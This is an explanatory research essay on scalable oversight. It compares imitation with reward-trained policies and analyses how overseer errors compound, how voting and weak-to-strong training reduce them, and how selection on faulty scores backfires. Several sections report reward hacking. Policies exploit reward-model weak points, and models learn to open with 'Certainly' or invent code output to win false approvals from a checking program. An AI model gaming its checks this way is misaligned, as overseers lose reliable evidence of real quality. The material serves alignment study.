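A reward-trained policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because it had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered its score by about five points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitator of the same size. On a scale of 1 to 7, labelers gave the top rating to 45% of this policy's summaries, compared with 20% of the imitator's and 23% of the posters'. Although the policy had trained only on Reddit, its summaries of news articles were nearly as good as those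 of a same-sized model that had trained on news summaries, and about half as long.

These gaps overstate the effect of switching methods, because the overseer changed too. The imitator learned from one- or two-line summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, while the reward model learned from trained labelers in close contact with the researchers. Labelers also judged the final comparison. In a fair test, the same labelers would have written a similar number of good summaries for a model to copy. Stiennon and colleagues said they had not done this because of the cost.

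Another of their measurements, which avoids some of this trouble, was how often various automatic scores agreed with labelers about which of two summaries was better. For pairs written by the reward-trained policy, the log probability that an imitator assigned to each summary agreed with labelers at most half the time, no better than chance. The reward models agreed 62% of the time. ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, fell from about 57% agreement on the imitator's summaries to about 50% on the reward-trained policy's. Similarity to the posters' writing was therefore of little use for judging the reward-trained policy's summaries, while the learned reward was still informative.

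Using an earlier reward model, the team trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, so that each could move farther from the imitator. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference dropped below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Quality also rose and then fell when the team optimized ROUGE by best-of-n, but it peaked sooner and at a much lower level. Gao and colleagues later fitted formulas to curves like these.

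### Answers from the web

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a better-matched pair of overseers. The OpenAI team gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model could search, click links, scroll and quote passages before writing an answer with references.

People used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People also made about 21,500 comparisons between the models' answers, and the team trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these. Demonstrators and judges used very similar criteria. The team then optimized against the reward model with PPO and with best-of-n.

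For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, judges preferred the best of 64 answers to the plain imitator's answer 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO policy's answer to the imitator's only 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that best-of-64 can visit many more websites and choose among the answers afterward. They also suggested that PPO may have found the reward model's weak points more easily because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitators and best-of-n. By the formula for best-of-n, choosing among 64 answers moves the policy at most 3.2 nats, so a small amount of optimization was enough for a large gain.

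The best-of-64 answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitates the demonstrators should win about 50% of the time, or slightly more if it copies what they have in common and leaves out their individual mistakes. The 56% result is therefore modest but direct evidence that using rewards can make a model's answers better than those of the people it imitated.

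All such comparisons call for caution, because a weak imitation baseline can easily make rewards look better than they are. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the original gap between imitation and PPO just by tuning how long the imitator trained and how random its answers were. They chose these settings using human ratings and the reward model's score, and tuning with a reward model is itself a little reward optimization.

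### Book summaries

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing both versions inside an amplification-like scheme. The reward-trained models that beat the imitators on whole books had also trained on much more human data, so the team ran a separate experiment in which the same labelers supplied both demonstrations and comparisons, and models with 6 billion parameters trained on measured amounts of each:

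| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations, then 5,000 comparisons | About as good as imitation of 10,000 demonstrations |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then 10,000 comparisons | Significantly better than imitation of 20,000 demonstrations |

Imitation gave diminishing returns. Early on, another demonstration helped about as much as another comparison, but after 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, comparisons helped far more. They were also three times as fast to collect. The second row's data therefore took about as much human time to collect as 13,300 demonstrations, but gave better results than 20,000 demonstrations.

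This is the cleanest evidence from the period that rewards make better use of an overseer's time than imitation does. But to save labor, the team ran the experiment only on the lowest level of the tree, where the model summarizes a passage of the book itself. Labelers at that level could read the whole passage instead of depending on the model's summaries, so the controlled comparison covers only the part of the scheme with the least amplification.

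Reward optimization was less successful higher in the tree. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on its first branch, and the last of the large models was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues found reinforcement learning difficult at these levels, perhaps partly because errors compounded. Labelers rated full-book summaries well below the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. Each summarization task was also its own training episode, so the model was not penalized when a bad summary of one passage spoiled the summary above it. The inputs at each level usually came from an older model, so the new model trained on summaries unlike the ones it would later have to work with. DAgger addresses this same mismatch, which arose here under reward optimization.

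### Imitation and reinforcement learning since 2025

More recent studies usually call imitation "supervised fine-tuning" (SFT), and many check answers with a program instead of a human judge. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how well SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) prepare a model for rules it hasn't trained on. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then trained it further with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation for each.

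In one task, the model got four playing cards and had to combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was then tested with relative ones such as "left". The results below are for the text-only versions.

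| Test with changed rules | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is what we would expect if the model had learned to copy compass directions regardless of what the prompt asked for. It doesn't seem to show that the model had lost its ability to navigate. In versions with images, RL also improved performance on cards of a different color and in unfamiliar cities, while SFT made it worse.

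RL needed imitation first, though. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage (SFT), every RL run failed, because the model gave rambling responses in which the checking program couldn't find an answer to score. RL also couldn't recover performance on the changed rules when it started from a heavily overtrained SFT model. Part of the gain came from letting the model retry after feedback from the checking program. RL raised the score on the changed card rules by 6 points with ten attempts, but by only half a point with one.

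The study shows what imitation can miss, but its setup favors rewards. The checking program never accepts a wrong equation, while a human overseer or a reward model might. The demonstrations were also narrow, which puts any imitation method at a disadvantage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to explain much of the difference by looking at the training data. It cites evidence that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or beat RL in some settings, especially for small models, and it tries to close the remaining gap by filtering the SFT examples.

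### Why a reward model helps at all

The benefit of a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons is surprising. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and that sampling new answers from the policy adds none. In theory, then, RLHF should do no better than DPO when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

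Swamy and colleagues tested whether using a reward model improves Reddit summaries by training two sets of models with the same starting point, human data and optimizer. One set learned directly from the human comparisons with DPO. For the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less human data. The second method also improved models that had already been trained with the first, without new human judgments.

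Experiments tested several explanations for the advantage. It does not appear to come from new samples making optimization easier, because nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped. More varied data for the reward model does not appear to explain it either, because the advantage remained when all the data came from a single policy. The explanation the tests did not rule out was that a model that judges summaries well can be simpler than one that writes them well. Training finds the simple reward model first, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that score well under some simple reward model. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

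This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than writing. Two experiments tested this. The first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. The second restored the normal length but replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order, and the advantage disappeared. A judge has to know the reference summary to score this way, and a writer who knows it can copy it.

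## What happens to an overseer's random errors in each version?

The overseers in these experiments made mistakes, but rewards still improved the models. How much a mistake matters depends on whether the overseer would make it again. A redrawn error, such as pressing the wrong button, occurs independently by chance each time she judges an answer. If she makes the same error whenever a certain kind of answer appears, such as always mistaking confident writing for accurate writing, the error is fixed.

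### An overseer who is wrong 1% of the time

Suppose an overseer randomly writes a bad answer 1% of the time. A policy that copies her exactly will do the same. That may be tolerable for a single answer, but imitative amplification builds each answer out of many. If the amplified overseer combines ten answers and any bad one spoils the result, she fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. The next model copies that failure rate, and combining ten of its answers raises the rate to 63%. After a third round, fewer than one answer in 20,000 is good. A lower starting rate only delays the problem. If the overseer starts at one failure in a million, the rate reaches 63% after six rounds.

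If the overseer instead scores answers from 0 to 1, and 1% of her scores are arbitrary, a good answer that deserves 0.9 will average between 0.891 and 0.901, and a bad one that deserves 0.3 will average between 0.297 and 0.307. Only answers whose true scores differ by about 0.01 or less can switch order. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only about 0.01, so a well-trained policy should still avoid very bad answers.

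This argument holds only if scores have a limited range. If an overseer could mistype 1 as 1,000, a 1% error rate could add ten points to an answer's average. The argument also requires many judgments to average over. Reinforcement learning provides them, because each update draws on many sampled answers and similar answers recur. Best-of-n may not, because it usually scores each candidate once. If 1% of scores are accidental top marks, a search over 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one. Judging the winner a second time would expose most of these accidents.

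A second judgment doesn't help with fixed errors. Suppose the overseer is perfectly consistent, but always gives top marks to a particular 1% of possible answers that don't deserve them. A search that draws independent candidates will meet one of these answers with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Candidates searched | Chance that at least one is overrated |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

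Once the search finds an overrated answer, no accurately scored answer can beat it. The chance of finding one follows the same formula as amplification's failure rate, except that n is now the number of answers searched instead of the number combined. Making fixed errors rarer helps less than it seems to, because even if the overseer overrated only one answer in 10,000, a training run of a million independent samples would include about 100 overrated answers.

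Imitation is much less exposed to these mistakes, because the policy can copy a bad answer only if the overseer writes it herself. If she holds a false belief about one topic in a hundred, the policy will probably learn that belief too, but nothing in its training steers it toward that topic.

### How a reward model makes accidents permanent

In RLHF, the policy trains against a reward model, which can turn a labeler's random errors into fixed ones. Suppose a labeler compares two summaries and picks the worse one by accident. She would probably choose correctly if asked again, but she isn't, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to whatever set the worse summary apart. After training, the reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the policy can collect the undeserved reward repeatedly.

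Other labels can correct a random error if enough of them concern the same feature. Suppose 1,000 unusual features of summaries each appear in a single comparison, and labelers are wrong 1% of the time. The reward model will learn the wrong preference about roughly ten of the features. If each feature appears in three comparisons and the majority decides, the expected number falls to 0.3. But if labelers are wrong 25% of the time, the expected number only falls from 250 to 156.

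*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) writes the expected training loss at an input x as

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the correct label + ρ(x) × loss on wrong labels

where ρ(x) is the chance that the label is wrong. Ordinary training lowers the sum, so it fits the wrong labels along with the right ones. Where ρ(x) is below one half, enough data for a two-way choice will still favor the right answer. Where it is above one half, more data makes the model more confident of the wrong one.

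This kind of damage can be hard to see in the reward model's training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) compared rewards learned with and without labeling errors. The reward learned with errors looked closer to the true reward on the situations used for reward learning, but it was farther away on the situations that reinforcement learning later visited. Adding more noisy preference data also seemed to make the problem worse.

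Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained reward models on labels with 25% noise. Policies trained against any one of these models overoptimized it. Combining several reward models largely prevented this, even in much longer training runs, and the benefit persisted at 35% noise. Separately trained networks probably fit the same bad labels in somewhat different ways, which would make it harder for a bad answer to score well on all of them.

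In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger experiment in which more data did help. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random once and kept it throughout training, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach still rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) grows slowly, by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

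The noise was also fairly benign. Aouad and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to set how likely each label was to be wrong, so most of the wrong labels were on nearly tied pairs, and the mistakes were independent. By contrast, a labeler who consistently prefers confident writing makes the same mistake in thousands of comparisons, and averaging over more of her labels doesn't remove it.

### Voting away the failures

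For imitative amplification, Christiano thought some defense against compounding failures was necessary. He called it reliability amplification: using many copies of a policy that usually works to build one that works more reliably. His basic scheme for a single decision was a vote:

1. Draw three copies of the policy at random.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each copy approve any of the proposals it finds acceptable.
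4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose each of the three copies is bad with probability ε. The vote fails if two or more are bad, which happens with probability about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. Exactly one copy is bad about 3% of the time, and picking a proposal at random would fail in a third of those cases, which brings the total back to about 1%. So the scheme gains nothing unless the two good copies can recognize each other's proposals as good. At best, they always can, and the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε².

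In that best case, voting can reduce errors faster than they compound. If ten answers have each passed a vote, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 30ε², which is less than ε when ε is below about 3.3%. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, but a rate of 5% rises to 7% after one round.

If good copies recognize each other only some of the time, a vote may just divide the failure rate by a constant R. It also costs some capability, Δ, because the copies spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task. A round of ordinary amplification adds capability Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Undoing that takes log R′ / log R votes, so the whole process makes progress only if

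Δ′ > Δ × log R′ / log R

Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain. He wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the plan of building a strong aligned agent from weak ones.

The scheme assumes that the policy has a small chance of failing on any input. If a copy fails 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three copies fails 65% of the time, so voting makes failure more likely. Voting reduces errors that vary randomly from copy to copy, but it reinforces errors that most copies repeat.

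It also assumes that good copies can agree. Ordinary computers guard against faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result, which works because there is one right result. A question put to an AI may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that give different good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks make agreement harder. Each copy may have its own plan, and once the group adopts one copy's first step, the group may depend on that copy to finish the job. The copies would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

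Finally, the copies must be about equally capable. A bad copy that is much smarter than the others could talk them into an error too subtle for them to notice.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a simpler kind of voting. One model writes an answer, several independent copies of a checker vote on it, and the model writes a new one if too few approve. In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem and then came under pressure to accept a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Checkers approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of generating one answer. In a second test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret, and six checkers cut leaks from 22% to 3.2%.

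The failure rate provably falls exponentially with the resources used if at least one good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad answer. Otherwise, stricter checking can make failure more likely. If checkers approve one bad answer 90% of the time and each good answer 80%, requiring 20 unanimous approvals makes that bad answer about ten times as likely to pass as a good one.

Even milder fixed errors greatly increase the resources required. If all the wrong answers to the math problem had the same approval rate, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take about 50 times the resources needed for a single answer. With a separate approval rate for each sampled answer, the estimate rises to 109 times. Neither estimate accounts for a rare bad answer that the sample missed, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that their condition is impossible to guarantee when there are so many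 possible answers.

### Copies that are more reliable than the original

So far we have assumed that a perfect copy repeats its overseer's mistakes at the same rate. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Richard Möhn's plan to test this. Möhn would take the amplification code that Christiano and colleagues had used on algorithmic tasks, adapt it to reinforcement learning, and deliberately make the overseer fail. He wanted to know when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it, and therefore whether a separate step like voting is always necessary.

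Möhn began with the existing supervised version. His code repository, *rmoehn/amplification*, describes a tiny model for the permutation task that could run on an ordinary computer in about 25 minutes. In these experiments, the model became more reliable than the amplified overseer it was copying. Möhn found this encouraging, but said his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes.

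The project never reached its reinforcement learning phase. Christiano had funded nine months of work, and two other funds then turned Möhn down, as he explains in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). The project therefore tested only one of the two versions of amplification, though it could have compared them directly.

The way a model chooses its answers may explain his result. Suppose an overseer gives the right position in a permutation 90% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. A model that copies the overseer exactly assigns a 90% probability to the right position. It will be wrong 10% of the time if it samples from its probabilities, but never if it always gives its most probable answer. Choosing the most probable answer is a kind of majority vote over the overseer's past answers, so it fails on questions that the overseer usually gets wrong.

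*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied a related effect in language models by training stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger student often became more accurate than its teacher, and the strongest students copied the teacher's mistakes less than smaller students did. In tests with artificial labels, students did worse with errors they could easily simulate than with random errors, even when the labels were equally accurate overall.

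Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain that a student corrects its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. If a teacher mislabels a few scattered positive film reviews as negative, a student that already groups similar reviews together would have to mislabel many similar reviews to copy those mistakes, so it fits the labels better by ignoring the mistakes. But if the teacher mislabels every sarcastic review and the student can recognize sarcasm, the student can learn that mistake exactly.

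Unlike voting, this can remove some fixed errors, provided they are hard for the student to represent. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher, so a student that matched every label would gain nothing. Too much training can bring the student closer to matching every label. In a theoretical model from *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student already has a hard general skill from earlier training and learns an easier specialized skill from the teacher. Training too long on the teacher's labels can make it forget the general skill.

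Combining several teachers improves the student a little, by up to 3.2% in *EnsemW2S* (2024). Agrawal, Ding and colleagues trained a series of weak models, each concentrating on the words earlier ones had gotten wrong, and labeled the student's data with a weighted combination of them.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Since 2025, many studies have deliberately corrupted the rewards in reinforcement learning. Most use math or programming problems, where a program can check the answers, so experimenters know the true reward and can see how far training departs from it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks and concluded that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

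An overseer who only passes or fails answers can make two kinds of mistake. Let a be the rate of false approvals, the share of bad answers that she passes, and b the rate of false rejections, the share of good answers that she fails. If the mistakes are random, a good answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a bad one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With both error rates at 1%, J is 0.98, and with both at 40% it is 0.2. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This popular method samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation. If p is the policy's probability of giving a bad answer, then in an idealized model

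dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. On this account, random errors slow learning down but do not change where it ends up, provided the policy sometimes gives a right answer to begin with.

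Their experiments on Python programming confirmed the boundary at J = 0, but real training runs are finite, so errors can still lower a model's score when J is above 0. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more computation could close such gaps by having small models write more answers to each grade-school math problem, but the gaps persisted.

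A KL penalty makes the loss permanent even in theory. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between a good answer and a bad one from 1 to J. Under a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy therefore multiplies the odds of the good answer by only exp(J / β) instead of exp(1 / β). When β is 0.05, this hardly matters if J is 0.98, but if J is 0.2, the factor drops from about 485 million to about 55.

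Someone who knows the error rates can correct for them by subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J. The result equals the true reward on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) estimates the rates and adjusts the training signal in a similar way. But dividing by a small J magnifies the random variation, and the correction assumes a single error rate for all good answers and a single rate for all bad ones.

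Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. In the results that Gupta and Joshi compiled, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of math problems when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

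Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, redrew the errors every time a programming problem came up. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reversing the rewards of every answer to a problem 20% of the time cost less than one percentage point on average, and doing so 30% of the time cost about two. The experiment was small enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. They also compared different patterns of error at the same 10% rate:

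| What they reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% |
| Every test result for every answer to a problem | 88.3% |
| One test's results, for every answer | 88.1% |
| Every test result for one answer | 86.3% |
| Single test results | 85.2% |

GRPO learns by comparing answers to the same problem. Reversing all of their rewards together exactly reverses the comparison, so a 10% chance of this multiplies the average update by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 and leaves its direction unchanged. Errors made separately on each answer distort the comparisons between answers. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only two to six runs per pattern.

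### Wrong answer keys and meaningless rewards

In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, an answer scored wrongly on one pass through the data could be scored correctly on the next, but an error in an answer key repeats on every pass. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied such errors in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned well from wrong answers to math problems, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were correct.

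Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct answer keys, which left 12,769 with wrong keys. A model trained on these scored 8 to 10 points lower on math tests than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When half the keys were wrong, accuracy was over three points lower, and several improved training algorithms didn't help. They also checked 600 examples from a real dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

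The percentages in these studies aren't comparable. Reversing half of all rewards at random makes J zero and leaves nothing to learn from, while giving half of the problems wrong answer keys leaves the other half intact. The wrong keys also came from a model's mistakes, so they rewarded errors that a similar policy was already likely to make.

Good test results don't always show that a policy has learned from its rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on a standard math test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to raise scores for Llama and OLMo models.

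They attribute this to GRPO, which limits the size of each update in a way that favors answers the model was already likely to give. Random rewards can then strengthen a useful habit from earlier training, such as reasoning in code. Alternatively, the model may have already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi describe research in which the model, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards can help even without such contamination. The question remains open, and it affects much of the evidence on random errors, because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

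### False approvals and false rejections

Random false rejections and random false approvals reduce J by the same amount, but fixed errors affect the policy differently depending on their kind. A fixed false rejection lowers the policy's reward, and the policy can learn to answer another way, while a fixed false approval raises its reward and so gives it no incentive to change.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models, which got about 20% of the sums right at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate checking program. They then built specific faults into the program.

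False rejections mostly delay learning. When the program rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid the format and then improved as usual. In an extreme case, the program rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. False rejections do more harm when the model cannot avoid them, as when the program rejects every answer on a subject.

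False approvals were more dangerous. When the program passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. But once nearly every answer earned full reward, they had nothing left to learn from, and accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", they learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% when the program graded accurately.

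Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the policy uses the trigger at the start and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. Common triggers that go with bad answers lead to collapse, and those that go with good answers usually lead to a plateau. Rare triggers that go with bad answers tend to disappear before they do any harm, because the policy learns to give better answers first. This limits the simple search argument, because reinforcement learning does not examine every possible answer. A fixed error may go unexploited if the policy seldom encounters it early on.

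Some naturally occurring false approvals also seem harmless. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests for programming problems passed some wrong programs and raised the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on new problems didn't fall, and the false approvals didn't become more common over 800 steps.

Error rates measured before training are therefore a poor way to choose an overseer. In one version of the arithmetic experiment, the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept near misses on one side only. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed their guesses consistently in one direction.

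## How much does selecting on a faulty score cost?

An overseer's error rate doesn't show how large her errors are or which answers they affect. Both matter when she gives graded scores and training favors the highest-scoring answers. Depending on their size and location, the errors can waste some of the search, cancel everything optimization had gained, or leave the answers worse than they would have been without it.

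### Independent normal noise

Suppose each answer has a true quality X and gets a score U = X + Z, where Z is the overseer's error. Assume that X and Z are both normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. The errors can be fixed or redrawn. X and U are then jointly normal, which makes an answer's expected quality proportional to its score, with slope Cov(X, U) / Var(U). Independence makes Cov(X, U) equal to Var(X), so

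expected quality of an answer scoring u = u × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

In best-of-1000 selection with both variances equal to 1, the scores have a variance of 2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages √2 times that, or 4.58. The formula halves this, so the chosen answer's true quality averages 2.29. If the score had no error, true quality would average 3.24.

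A perfect score could find an answer worth 2.29 among only about 56 candidates, so the noise has wasted most of the search. More searching still helps, though, and with a million candidates the chosen answer's true quality averages 3.4. Noisier scores only slow the improvement. If the error variance is 9, best-of-1000 still gains about 1. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that when this kind of noise is the only problem, the answer with the highest score is still the best one to choose.

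Now suppose a policy copies an overseer whose own answers have the same spread of quality. A perfect copy averages 0, which is 2.29 worse than the noisy search. Scoring errors can't make it any worse, because nobody scores its answers, but copying badly can. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and δ is the KL divergence between the overseer and the copier, Pinsker's inequality gives

copier's shortfall ≤ √(δ/2)

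A copier 0.02 nats away from the overseer is therefore at most 0.1 worse than her on average. The bound holds for KL divergence in either direction. It covers only the copier's shortfall from the overseer, so her own mistakes add to the loss.

### The optimizer's curse

In the best-of-1000 example, the winner's score overstates its quality by 2.29, even though the errors average zero across all the candidates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and someone estimates their values with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such projects, the expected disappointment is about 2.

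The curse is smaller when the options differ in true value. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error in the original paper, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the three true values are one unit apart, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three units apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

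The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average before comparing them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this version of the problem the easiest to beat, because you can "just use Bayes". Shrinking corrects the expected values, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 from a judge whose error variance is 3 has an expected quality of 1. An answer that scores 3 from a judge whose error variance is 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, so it is the better choice.

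This curse doesn't affect the grading of a copier's answers, because nobody has picked out the highest-scoring answers. If the judge's errors average zero, her scores for a random sample of the copier's answers will be right on average.

### The most a KL budget can buy

Even a perfect score gives diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the best one's quality only from 3.24 to 4.86. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that applies to any way of optimizing a policy if quality is normally distributed under the starting policy.

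The derivation uses a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f,

average of f under P ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q)

Let Q be the starting policy, with average quality μ and standard deviation σ, and let P be the optimized policy, at most K nats away. Choose f = t(X − μ) for some positive number t. For a normal distribution, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

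gain in average quality ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so we can use the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The result is

gain in average quality ≤ σ√(2K)

Best-of-1000 uses 5.9 nats of KL divergence, which puts the ceiling at 3.44σ. Selecting on a perfect score reaches 3.24σ. If selection depends only on a noisy score, the ceiling is multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. In the earlier example that correlation is 0.71, so the ceiling is 2.43σ. The ceiling grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling it takes four times the divergence. For best-of-n, that means going from 1,000 candidates to about 50 billion.

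Reversing the sign of X in the same argument shows that a copier can fall below the overseer by at most σ√(2δ), where δ is now D(copier ‖ overseer) and σ is the standard deviation of quality among her answers. A copier would reach this limit only if its departures from her answers were as harmful as possible, and nothing in imitation training favors such departures.

### When a few errors are enormous

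The ceiling relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make extreme values very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

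The trick is to give an absurdly high-scoring answer very occasionally. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³:

| Scores made more likely | Old chance | New chance | Rise in average score | KL cost, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

The second policy gains as much score as the first with about a five-hundredth of the KL divergence. If true quality is normally distributed, the ceiling above limits the second policy's change in quality to 0.024σ. A KL penalty therefore can't reliably prevent this kind of failure, because it is almost zero for a policy whose high score is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think ordinary training would more likely raise the score and the KL divergence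 together.

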